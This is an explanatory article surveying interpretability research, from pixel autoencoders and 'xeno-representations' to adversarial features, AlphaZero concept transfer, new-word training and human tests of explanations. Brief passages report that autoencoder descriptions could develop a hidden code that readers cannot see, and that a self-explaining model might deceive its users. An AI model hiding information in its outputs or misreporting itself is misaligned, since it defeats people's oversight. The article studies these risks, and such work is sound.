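Changing ten pixels to random colours doubled the model's perplexity, though a viewer would still recognise the drawing. The exact colours may carry information about the text. Alternatively, random colours may be so unlike the decoder's training data that its output goes wrong whether or not those pixels carried information. Furuichi and Phan say the mechanism is unclear, and they give no matching figures for positions where the picture is unrecognisable.

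The visible subject has some influence. For the prompt "My favorite animal is the", the model's likeliest next word was "elephant". Replacing the picture at "the" with the drawing of a bird changed the prediction to "bird", and the drawing of milk changed it to "milk", although that makes no sense in the sentence. Over 72 trials with 18 concepts at four positions, the new concept came first in 14 and reached the top ten in 37. Before the replacement, its typical rank was between 750th and 1,330th, depending on the position. So the drawing usually pushes the prediction toward its subject, but predicting the next word from the drawing alone would be wrong most of the time.

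These results come from one small model, one layer and one training run with one random seed. The fixed set of 1,613 drawings also limits the method. Every picture a viewer can recognise shows a concept the researchers chose beforehand, and a token about tax law gets a poor match or noise. The method avoids drawing a robot, but it still sorts the model's activations into human visual categories.

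### Information the reader does not see

The size of the hidden part is easy to estimate for the pictures. With 32 colours, each pixel can carry 5 bits, so a picture of 1,024 pixels can carry 5,120 bits. Picking one drawing out of 1,613 takes fewer than 11 bits. A viewer who correctly recognises a ram has therefore received about 0.2% of what the picture could carry, and the decoder can use the rest.

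Text can also carry information that readers don't notice. If a sentence can take 16 equally natural forms, the choice among them can carry 4 bits without changing what a reader understands, and 20 such sentences could carry 80 bits. The paraphrasing tests suggest that Natural Language Autoencoders make little use of this so far, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce a hidden code. In both systems, the main training goal rewards any detail that helps the decoder, whether or not a person would notice it.

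One remedy is to rebuild the activation from the reader's version of the message. For the Pixel Auto-Encoder, this would mean replacing every picture with the clean drawing it most resembles and measuring the perplexity again. Furuichi and Phan replaced only one picture at a time, so their results don't show how well the model would run on the drawings alone. With a sparse autoencoder, a person could estimate each feature's strength from its label, and the decoder could rebuild the activation from those estimates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to this test when they cut each description to two or three sentences. Reconstruction became much worse, which they attributed to the content the summaries left out. A reader who remembers only the gist of a 500-token description has lost much of the same content.

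## Can a network use distinctions for which people have no concept?

Descriptions and pictures leave out much of what an activation contains, but a longer description could often supply what is missing. A harder case would be a distinction that a network uses but no description could convey, because people have no matching concept. In September 2026 Pierucci and colleagues argued that large language models may contain such distinctions, which they call xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign".

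They write M for the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the set that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. Xeno-representations are the distinctions in M but not in H. The claim that a model has them is about how it sorts its inputs, so it can be true without a hidden agent that has its own goals, like the shoggoth.

People can have a concept of something even if they have no word for it or can't perceive it. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, but English speakers can also see and describe the difference. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but physicists have a concept of it. Much of the evidence on xeno-representations concerns missing words or missing perception, so it only indirectly supports the claim that networks use distinctions for which people have no concept.

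### Locating a representation without interpreting it

Interpretability researchers usually locate and interpret an internal representation together, but Pierucci and colleagues want to separate the two tasks. Locating a representation means being able to find, measure and change it, while interpreting it means saying in human terms what it stands for.

An engineer who receives the two-unit network without any labels can record that h2 is above zero for only one of the four inputs, and that forcing h2 to zero changes the output for that input from 0 to 2. Both facts hold even if the engineer never thinks of the label "both on".

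A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three criteria. Researchers must be able to find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts, and changing it must affect the model's computation or behaviour. The available ways of describing it must also produce weak or inconsistent descriptions while the structure stays the same. The circle of weekdays meets the first two criteria but fails the third, because it has an obvious label.

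Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for candidate distinctions by starting with a direction, curve or pattern that recurs across prompts, before anyone has guessed its meaning. Researchers would strengthen it, or replace it with a suitable reference value, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. They would look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because a search through enough structures and outcomes will turn up a striking match by chance. The outcome they measure could be something nobody would normally check, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a".

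Another proposal is to move an activation gradually from "love" towards Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof. A midpoint always exists, because one can average any two activations, which are lists of numbers. Pierucci and colleagues accept that the midpoint means nothing unless the model uses it in a stable way. The research on weekdays gives a reason for caution, since Gupta and colleagues studied a model that arranges the days in a circle and found nothing that filled the gaps between them.

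Pierucci and colleagues report no such experiment, and their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One example, the "echoid", would make distant words in a text more likely to share a feature of their spelling. They say people could describe this regularity completely, so the echoid would be odd but would not meet their own definition of a xeno-representation.

The third criterion also can't distinguish a representation for which people have no concept from one that nobody has worked out yet. For example, the computation in networks that multiply remainders looked disorderly until a researcher put the numbers in a suitable order. Before that, it might have met all three criteria. Pierucci and colleagues grant that a candidate with a clear effect may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation, so how much we can learn from a failed search for a label depends on how thorough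 the search was.

### Methods that start from human labels

Researchers keep finding familiar concepts in networks, which is puzzling if networks use distinctions for which people have no concept. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that this happens because most methods look for familiar concepts.

Network Dissection, which David Bau and co-authors introduced in 2017, compares each unit of an image network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, parts, textures, materials and colours. People have outlined and labelled these things in a set of pictures, and the method gives each unit the label whose outlines best match the areas where the unit is active.

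TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), by Been Kim and co-authors, starts with a concept that the user chooses, such as "striped". The user supplies striped pictures and other pictures, and the program finds a direction in activation space that separates the two groups. It then measures whether a small step in that direction raises an output such as "zebra". A simpler tool, the probe, is a small classifier that a researcher trains to extract a labelled property from activations.

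These methods can return only answers that people have supplied in advance. Suppose a layer uses 100 distinctions, of which 40 match human concepts. A perfect method with every human concept in its vocabulary would find only those 40. Researchers could then truthfully report that everything they found had a familiar name, but they would report the same thing if the other 60 distinctions did not exist.

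Sparse autoencoders don't start from labels, and they produce features that nobody can name, such as the many incoherent ones in the DECODE study. Some of these may be distinctions that people lack, but others could be accidents of training, since a dictionary depends partly on its random starting numbers. Pierucci and colleagues also cite experiments by Menon and co-authors in which features matched properties of the input but had little influence on the computation. An unnamed feature would be a much better candidate for a distinction that people lack if it reappeared in several dictionaries and affected the model's behaviour.

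### Does counting show that such distinctions exist?

Pierucci and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about the number of possible distinctions. They treat a property of a layer as a set of its possible states. For example, "h2 is above zero" is the set of all states in which h2 is above zero. If activations can take any value in a continuous range, a layer has infinitely many possible states, and Georg Cantor proved that a set always has more subsets than members. The properties are therefore uncountable, so even an infinite numbered list could not include them all.

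A description, whether in English, algebra or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. One could list all such strings, starting with the shortest, so descriptions are countable. There are therefore more properties than descriptions, and some properties have no finite description.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to any system with continuous states. The water in a bath can have infinitely many heights, and most sets of heights have no finite description, but people don't conclude from this that a bath contains distinctions they can't understand. The same is true of the two-unit network if its inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. The unit h2 then has uncountably many properties in this sense, but "the amount by which the inputs' total exceeds 1, or else zero" still describes it completely.

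Properties without a finite description also don't support the argument, because no network computes them and no experiment could locate them. A trained network is a finite file of weights with a finite program to run it, so any distinction it draws has a finite description. For example, the file, the program and the name of a unit in the next layer together describe the set of activations that will switch that unit on. If researchers locate a structure by its coordinates or by a procedure, those coordinates or that procedure describe it.

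Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the number of states is finite. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the length of descriptions instead of on infinity. A layer with N possible states has 2^N properties, one for each set of states, and most of them would take an impossibly long description. In LFM3-1.7B, a layer's output of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each would have 2^32,768 possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 9,864 zeros. Specifying an arbitrary set of these states would take one bit per possible state.

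However, the weights determine every property that the model computes, and at 16 bits per weight they take up about 3.4 gigabytes. A person would need a much shorter description to understand a distinction, and counting subsets does not tell us how many of the model's distinctions lack one.

Pierucci and colleagues concede that the great majority of possible properties are arbitrary divisions of activation space, and that only experiments can show whether trained models use any properties that people can't interpret. They also expect a large overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mainly from human text and developers then shape them with human instructions and preferences. The counting argument counters the claim that every conceivable distinction must have a human description, but it gives no reason to expect a trained network to use a distinction that lacks one.

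### Useful patterns that people do not notice

Image classifiers provide some of the best evidence that networks rely on things people overlook. An adversarial example is a picture that has been changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often alter patterns that help to predict what a picture shows. Many researchers had regarded the wrong answers as flaws in the classifier.

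Their definitions use a label y, which is +1 or −1, and a feature f(x), which turns a picture x into a number that averages zero over all pictures. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

A useful feature is also robust if this average stays above zero after someone makes the most damaging allowed small change to each picture. Otherwise, it is non-robust.

An invented example shows how a pattern can be reliable but almost invisible. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and 1,000 particular pixels average 0.01 brighter than normal in pictures of dogs and 0.01 darker in pictures of cats. Each pixel also varies independently by about 0.1 from picture to picture, so no single pixel is much help in distinguishing dogs from cats. But the sum of the 1,000 differences from normal averages +10 for dogs and −10 for cats, with a typical variation of only about 3. A classifier using only the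 sign of this sum would make fewer than one mistake in 1,000 pictures. Darkening each of these pixels by 0.02, which a viewer would hardly notice, changes a dog's typical total from +10 to −10.

To look for such patterns in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that appear wrong. For each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they picked another label, for example at random. They changed the picture very slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it the new label. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".

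They trained a new classifier on these pictures, and it performed well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It could not have learned this from the visible content of the training pictures, which did not match the labels. It must have learned from the small changes, and the same patterns must occur in ordinary photographs.

The result caused a debate in the online journal Distill. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even researchers who were sceptical at first went on to replicate and extend it. The same paper describes a study in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of the set. So people may pick up on more of these patterns than they realise.

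Li, Wang and colleagues later challenged this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They made two versions of a dataset, one with only robust features and one with only non-robust features, and trained networks on each in several ways. The table gives two of their results for Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs. Each figure is a network's accuracy as a share of the accuracy that the same training method achieved with the original pictures.

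| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 88% | 65% |
| Restoring pictures from noise | 86% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training and not "truly useful". Their finding weakens the idea that classifiers have found deep structure in the world that people missed. But a shortcut is still a distinction that the network uses, so these features remain in M.

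Some adversarial examples may not involve unfamiliar patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the overlap between features, which could let a small change in one ordinary feature affect another. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes, and their experiment shows only that useful non-robust patterns are one cause.

These patterns are better evidence that people fail to perceive something than that they lack a concept for it. People don't notice the 1,000 pixels in the invented example, but they can understand a sum. A description of the patterns in a real classifier might be far longer, and nobody has shown whether a short one exists. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a method that forces its explanations to look natural, as the penalties in feature visualisation do, will hide patterns that the network relies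 on.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn new concepts from a neural network. AlphaZero became stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations. In a later paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that human players did not already have.

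Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and some inferior ones, and recorded the activations at each step. They write these as z⁺ for the preferred continuation and z⁻ for an inferior one. A program then found a vector v, with as few large entries as possible, for which

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a vector is a candidate for whatever the preferred plan increases. If the plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

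The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. They first tested whether a network could learn each concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

In the second stage, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from activation patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1%. This test can show that a pattern is unusual in human games, but not that players lack the idea, since they may know it and avoid it because they think it is bad.

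Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, then took part in a study. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and solved a new set. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
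| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but with results this varied it should be at least 0.3. The gain is still larger than chance would usually produce, although nearly half of it came from one player.

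No comparison group studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for such moves. They call the study a proof of concept.

In one of the puzzles the players learned from, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it farther, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn weakened the opposing king, so White could later give up the queen for a lasting advantage. A chess player can follow every step in familiar terms, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is less clear why AlphaZero's network groups this position with the other puzzles for the same concept.

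The first version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes this knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The study is evidence that networks can use ideas that people had not thought of but could learn, which Pierucci and colleagues distinguish from xeno-representations. It is weak evidence against the stronger claim that networks use concepts no person could learn, because the first filter removed concepts that another network could not learn from examples. A concept that no person could learn would probably have been removed before the grandmasters saw it.

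### Training a new word while the model stays fixed

The grandmasters learned from examples without a name for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for new words partly because a name would make such a concept easier to discuss and combine with others. They accept that a long description in existing words might also work, but compare this to describing a house every time one wants to mention it. Speakers can also combine the word "house" with other words, as in "houseboat".

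A new word can also prevent a false assumption. If researchers find a unit that tracks whether film reviews are positive and call it a "sentiment" unit, readers will expect it to match the human idea of sentiment. Hewitt and his co-authors would write something like "sentiment_M", as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs in ways nobody has studied.

They also propose a way to give a language model a new word. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The researcher adds a token with a new embedding, uses it in requests such as "Give me a ____ answer", and supplies pairs of replies, one with the desired property and one without.

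Training adjusts the new embedding to make the first kind of reply more probable relative to the second. Every other number in the model stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new token is absent. The researcher can use this method to teach the model a human concept, by choosing replies that illustrate it, or to find out what a difference that the model treats as important is, by choosing replies that differ in that way.

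Their first experiments mostly used new words to teach human concepts to a model. In one, they asked the language model Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number. A new word for variety made the guesses much more diverse.

To go in the other direction, they trained a word on the replies that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When they asked for replies that were extremely "good" in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. The difference is modest, but the word captured something about Gemma's ratings.

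### Asking for a "lack" answer

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more widely on a small version of Gemma 3. They trained new words for seven properties, such as brevity, flattery and giving wrong answers. On average, a new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual replies and the training examples.

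They then asked the model what the new words meant. Its synonyms for the word that produced single-sentence answers included "lack". To check this, they asked the model for "a lack answer", using the ordinary English word. The average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even stronger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because people see them as unrelated but they affect models similarly. In another example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer moved Gemma's replies 25% of the way towards the flattering training examples. Longer explanations worked much better than single words. An instruction that combined the model's answers to a dozen questions about a new word closed 83% of the gap on average.

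The effect of "lack" is surprising, but the distinction behind it is familiar, since everyone has a concept of a short answer. The researchers also relied on their own judgment that people would find the word unrelated. A person given such an odd request might well answer more briefly too. The odd phrasing may explain part of the effect, because asking for a "text" answer closed 60% of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because "record" is just as odd and had no effect.

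In another experiment, researchers trained a new word to stand for replies that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference reply. People can understand this definition, but they can't tell by reading whether a reply meets it. Requests containing the new word produced a reply that met the definition 67% of the time, compared with 28% for requests that contained five examples instead. A single token can thus represent a distinction that its users could not make themselves, although the researchers knew what this distinction was.

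*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) tests the method on Mistral 7B, where a new embedding has 4,096 numbers. A word for short answers reduced the average reply from 303 words to 53. An ordinary instruction to be brief reduced it to 55, so the new word had little advantage for a concept that people can already express.

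Their results also raise doubts about how well new words work in combination. A word for child-friendly answers closed 69% of the gap when they used it alone, but only 23% when they added the word for short answers. Hewitt and colleagues had found that combinations worked quite well in Gemma.

When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe child-friendly answers using the new word, it occasionally produced words that don't exist, such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". Park and colleagues suggest that these were failed attempts to output the new word, which the model had almost no training in writing, so they need not be evidence of a private vocabulary.

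### Would convergence make networks readable?

Some researchers expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close without people having to coin new words. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", by Minyoung Huh and co-authors, proposes that models converge towards the same statistical representation of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. A model trained on photographs and one trained on text would then represent cats and dogs as similar to about the same degree. If people's concepts also reflect the structure of the world, such models might become easier to understand as they improve.

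The evidence depends on how one measures similarity between two layers. Large layers can look alike by chance. One common score, linear centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same arrangement of inputs). For two layers of unrelated random numbers, it comes out at roughly

d / (d + n)

where d is the number of activations per layer and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.09 for layers with 100 activations, but 0.8 for layers with 4,000. An increase in similarity with model size could therefore come partly from the measure.

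In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić recalibrated such measures to account for model size. Pierucci and colleagues report that the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, but that models still tended to place the same inputs close together. Gröger and co-authors call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. For instance, two models might both place "cat" close to "kitten" but differ in how far they place either word from "tax".

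Even complete convergence between models would not show that people can understand them, because two networks could learn the same distinction without it matching any human concept. Adversarial examples are a partial case, since a change that fools one classifier often fools another trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers having learned similar non-robust features. If they are right, networks have converged on patterns that people do not notice.

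Networks can also differ from one another and still be readable. One network may use five circles to add remainders and another may use many more, but mathematicians can follow both.

Pierucci and colleagues also discuss a related hypothesis that features shared by independently trained networks are more likely to match activity in the human brain. This would make human-compatible structure in networks more plausible, but people can't name or describe everything their brains respond to.

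Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become better than people at more tasks. But superior ability is a poor measure of that gap. A pocket calculator multiplies far faster than any person, using steps that people understand completely, and part of AlphaZero's strength comes from searching many possible sequences of moves.

A more direct test would be whether people can learn a network's distinction. Researchers could find an unnamed structure that recurs in several models and affects their behaviour, show people inputs that activate it, and ask them to predict how it responds to new ones. If people learned to do this, they would have acquired the distinction, even if they had no word for it. If they failed, researchers would need to vary the examples and the teaching before concluding that people could not learn it.

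## How can one tell whether a depiction has helped its observer?

Researchers can also use prediction to test ordinary depictions, such as heat maps and written explanations. After studying one, a person may feel they understand the system, be able to predict what it will do, or make better decisions with it. These outcomes are easy to confuse, and researchers need to measure each separately.

Suppose an image classifier calls any animal on snow a wolf, and a heat map highlights the snow. To measure the feeling of understanding, a researcher asks people to rate how well they understand the classifier from 1 to 5. To measure prediction, the researcher shows them a photograph of a husky on snow and asks what the classifier will call it. The correct answer is "wolf", the classifier's output. To measure decisions, the researcher shows them the photograph with the classifier's label and asks which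 animal it is, and the correct answer is now "husky".

Someone who knows that the classifier labels a picture "wolf" whenever it contains snow will predict the label perfectly, even if they can't tell huskies from wolves. Naming the animal correctly doesn't show that a person has learned anything about the classifier, because someone who knows dogs well may do it by ignoring the classifier.

### The prediction test step by step

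The researcher runs the classifier on a set of photographs and records its labels, then randomly divides volunteers into groups. Every group studies the same photographs and labels. One group also sees the classifier's heat maps, and another sees heat maps unrelated to the classifier. The researcher then takes all the maps away, and everyone predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new photographs. The results below are invented.

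| What the 30 people in each group studied | Average correct out of 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and labels | 12 | 60% |
| The same, with irrelevant heat maps | 11.8 | 59% |
| The same, with the classifier's heat maps | 15 | 75% |

The classifier's maps raised accuracy by 15 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.25. The irrelevant maps did not help, so the gain didn't come simply from looking longer at a colourful picture. If individual scores typically vary by 3 photographs, the standard error of the difference between two groups is about 0.8, so a gain of 3 photographs is unlikely to be due to chance. With five people per group, the standard error would be 1.9, and the same gain could be due to chance.

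The new photographs must include many that the classifier gets wrong. If it were right about 18 of the 20, a volunteer who named each animal correctly would score 90% without knowing anything about the classifier. The maps must also be hidden during the test. Otherwise, if each map had the classifier's label printed in one corner, volunteers could make perfect predictions by reading it, without having learned anything.

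A poor result does not show why a depiction failed. A saliency map, for example, may be unfaithful, because it highlights pixels the classifier doesn't use, or it may be hard to read.

### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this kind of test with 1,150 people recruited online. They analysed the answers of about 240 people in each of three scenarios. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures and then predicted the labels of seven new ones.

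The first scenario used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't distinguish by shape, and the third used two species of fox that a classifier often confused. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for three of the six methods tested. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a picture, and Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions.

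| Help during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Irrelevant heat map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM helped most with the wolves, where people needed to notice the background. The plain gradient map made no significant difference there but was among the best for leaves. No method improved predictions for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak, since the irrelevant map was associated with slightly higher accuracy in the leaf scenario.

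They also checked whether a common measure of faithfulness could replace human tests. This measure removes the pixels a map ranks as most important and records how far the classifier's score drops. It poorly predicted how much a map helped people, and some of the least helpful maps scored among the highest.

Their explanation for the foxes is that a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both species, an observer still doesn't know whether the classifier depends on the ears' width, shape or colour. Across the three scenarios, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three scenarios are too few to rule out other causes, but the explanation is consistent with the maps showing only location.

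### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People often consult a depiction to decide whether to accept a system's answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested this use in 19 studies with 50 people each, mainly using photographs of birds. They hid the names of the species so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one; random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Besides Grad-CAM, the studies covered BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of a picture, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which compare parts of the picture with parts of training pictures. ProtoPNet combines these comparisons into a score, while ProtoTree arranges them as yes-or-no steps.

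| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Correct species picked when the classifier was right | Correct species picked when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72% | 67% | 71% | 26% |
| BagNet | 76% | 58% | 46% | 32% |
| ProtoPNet | 73% | 54% | 55% | Not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66% | 63% | 34% | Not tested |

Participants using Grad-CAM accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. When the classifier was wrong, they identified the correct species only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

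Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so some of that trust may be a general readiness to accept a computer's answer. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that the study asked for fine-grained ratings of vague ideas and hid numbers that the prototype systems use to reach their predictions.

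Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide. They rated it 3.7 out of 5 after reading how a method worked and 3.8 after the task, but 3.5 once they learned their scores. People in the ProtoTree study answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so they understood the form of the explanation but couldn't use it well for birds. Participants still valued explanations highly. They would switch to a system without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

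### Data scientists and charts that made sense

Professional experience doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a program that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Charts showed how much each fact about a person contributed to the prediction. The exercise contained six common problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, so the predictions jumped at that age.

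Four of the 11 data scientists noticed something odd about age. Another saw the peak and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important facts appeared to matter most. They were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable as people who saw the real charts. They were less confident in the program, so they did notice something, but few said they were suspicious. Across the survey, about two-thirds rated the program favourably on readiness to deploy.

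Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust interpretability tools too much. Some participants said they trusted the tools because they were publicly available and popular. No group worked without charts, so the study doesn't show that the charts made anyone's judgement worse. The models also used decision trees, not neural networks, and their data had columns with names such as "age", which make the charts easier to check than those of a hidden layer.

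### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its own answer in fluent English. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of a question. With GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

The largest gain, from 76% to 82%, was on questions with a changed context, but accuracy fell slightly on questions written by GPT-3.5. The explanations came in the second phase, so practice may account for part of this small improvement. The study is small, but it shows why a rise in confidence can't replace a prediction test.

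Because tests with people are slow, some researchers use a model instead of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to imitate the model being explained, with and without explanations, and uses the difference in accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations are to people. It cites earlier evidence that such scores rise with people's own judgements of usefulness. In the GPT-4 study, however, a language model's answers matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. The comparison is indirect because that model was not trained to imitate anyone, but the result is a reason to check any substitute against real people.

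Comparing an explanation only with no explanation also doesn't show how much help was possible. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) has a better design. In it, 29 people predict an agent's next action with a machine-written explanation, a basic template, an explanation by a human expert, or no explanation. The paper also looks at whether false statements in an explanation lead to worse predictions.

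Interactive explainers need tests of this kind too. Kim and colleagues, who built DECODE, mention tutorials that take users through a transformer step by step. The online participants in the heat-map and bird studies looked at fixed pictures, so those studies don't show whether lay readers learn more by operating a small network. A fair test would have one group of lay readers operate a network and another spend the same time on an ordinary article, then compare how well the two groups predict what a new network does.

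### A model that teaches its observer

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach people about itself. The model would converse with users, keep track of what they know and offer explanations without being asked. In one hypothetical example, a chess-playing language model finds out which ideas a player already understands and sets puzzles that go slightly beyond them. This would extend the work in which grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without any explanation.

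Some researchers propose measuring what a user has learned about a model by testing the user's predictions. After a conversation with the model, the user sees new requests and replies and guesses a property of each pair that depends on the model, such as whether it would rate the reply as good. If the user has learned, correctly, that the model favours flowery language, the guesses should improve. Where nobody can look up the right answer, the researchers suggest measuring a practical result, such as a rise in a chess player's rating.

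Such a test also needs a comparison group that spends the same time studying rated replies without a conversation. Otherwise the improvement could come from the examples alone.

The main drawback they admit is that a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. For high-stakes safety work, they therefore recommend methods that examine the inside of the network. They also acknowledge that models often have no information about why they behave as they do. A model may have no information, for instance, about how badly it handles long texts. Experiments would be hard to repeat, because each user's replies change what the model says next. The model could write a summary at the end for other people to check.

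For suspect models, they imagine researchers changing activations during the conversation and comparing the model's account with the effects. This would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's honesty. In its ordinary form, the method relies on a fluent, teacher-like conversation partner, which resembles the human figure that non-anthropomorphic depictions avoid. The method could easily raise observers' confidence more than their accuracy, as GPT-4's explanations did.

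### The case against looking inside

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that a system is explainable to the extent that people can use what it shows them to check, correct and coordinate their actions. Their example is a clinic that sends a patient with chest pain to a heart specialist the same day if a score reaches 2:

score = 1 (abnormal heart trace) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear non-cardiac cause)

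Troponin is a protein that doctors measure in the blood. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace scores 1.5 while the troponin test is pending. If the result is high, the score rises to 2.5 and the patient goes to the specialist. A nurse can work this out in advance. After the clinic switches to a chatbot, a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, and the chatbot replies that it depends on the overall picture.

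Pafla and colleagues doubt that looking inside the language model would help the doctor. Researchers must reduce the network to a manageable set of features and diagrams, which takes expert work and succeeds for only some prompts. They also supply many of the categories themselves and may then mistake these for the model's own. More fundamentally, Pafla and colleagues hold that people create what they want explained through what they do together, so it can't be found inside the network.

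In a second example, a waiting room screen shows ticket 9, then 31, 27 and 44. The AI system that sets the order displays its reasons, such as "higher risk", but the patients keep arguing. They stop when a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident and that two more emergencies will go before ticket 10. The clerk explains nothing about the system's computation, but everyone now knows what to expect and what to do.

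### Why researchers still need causes

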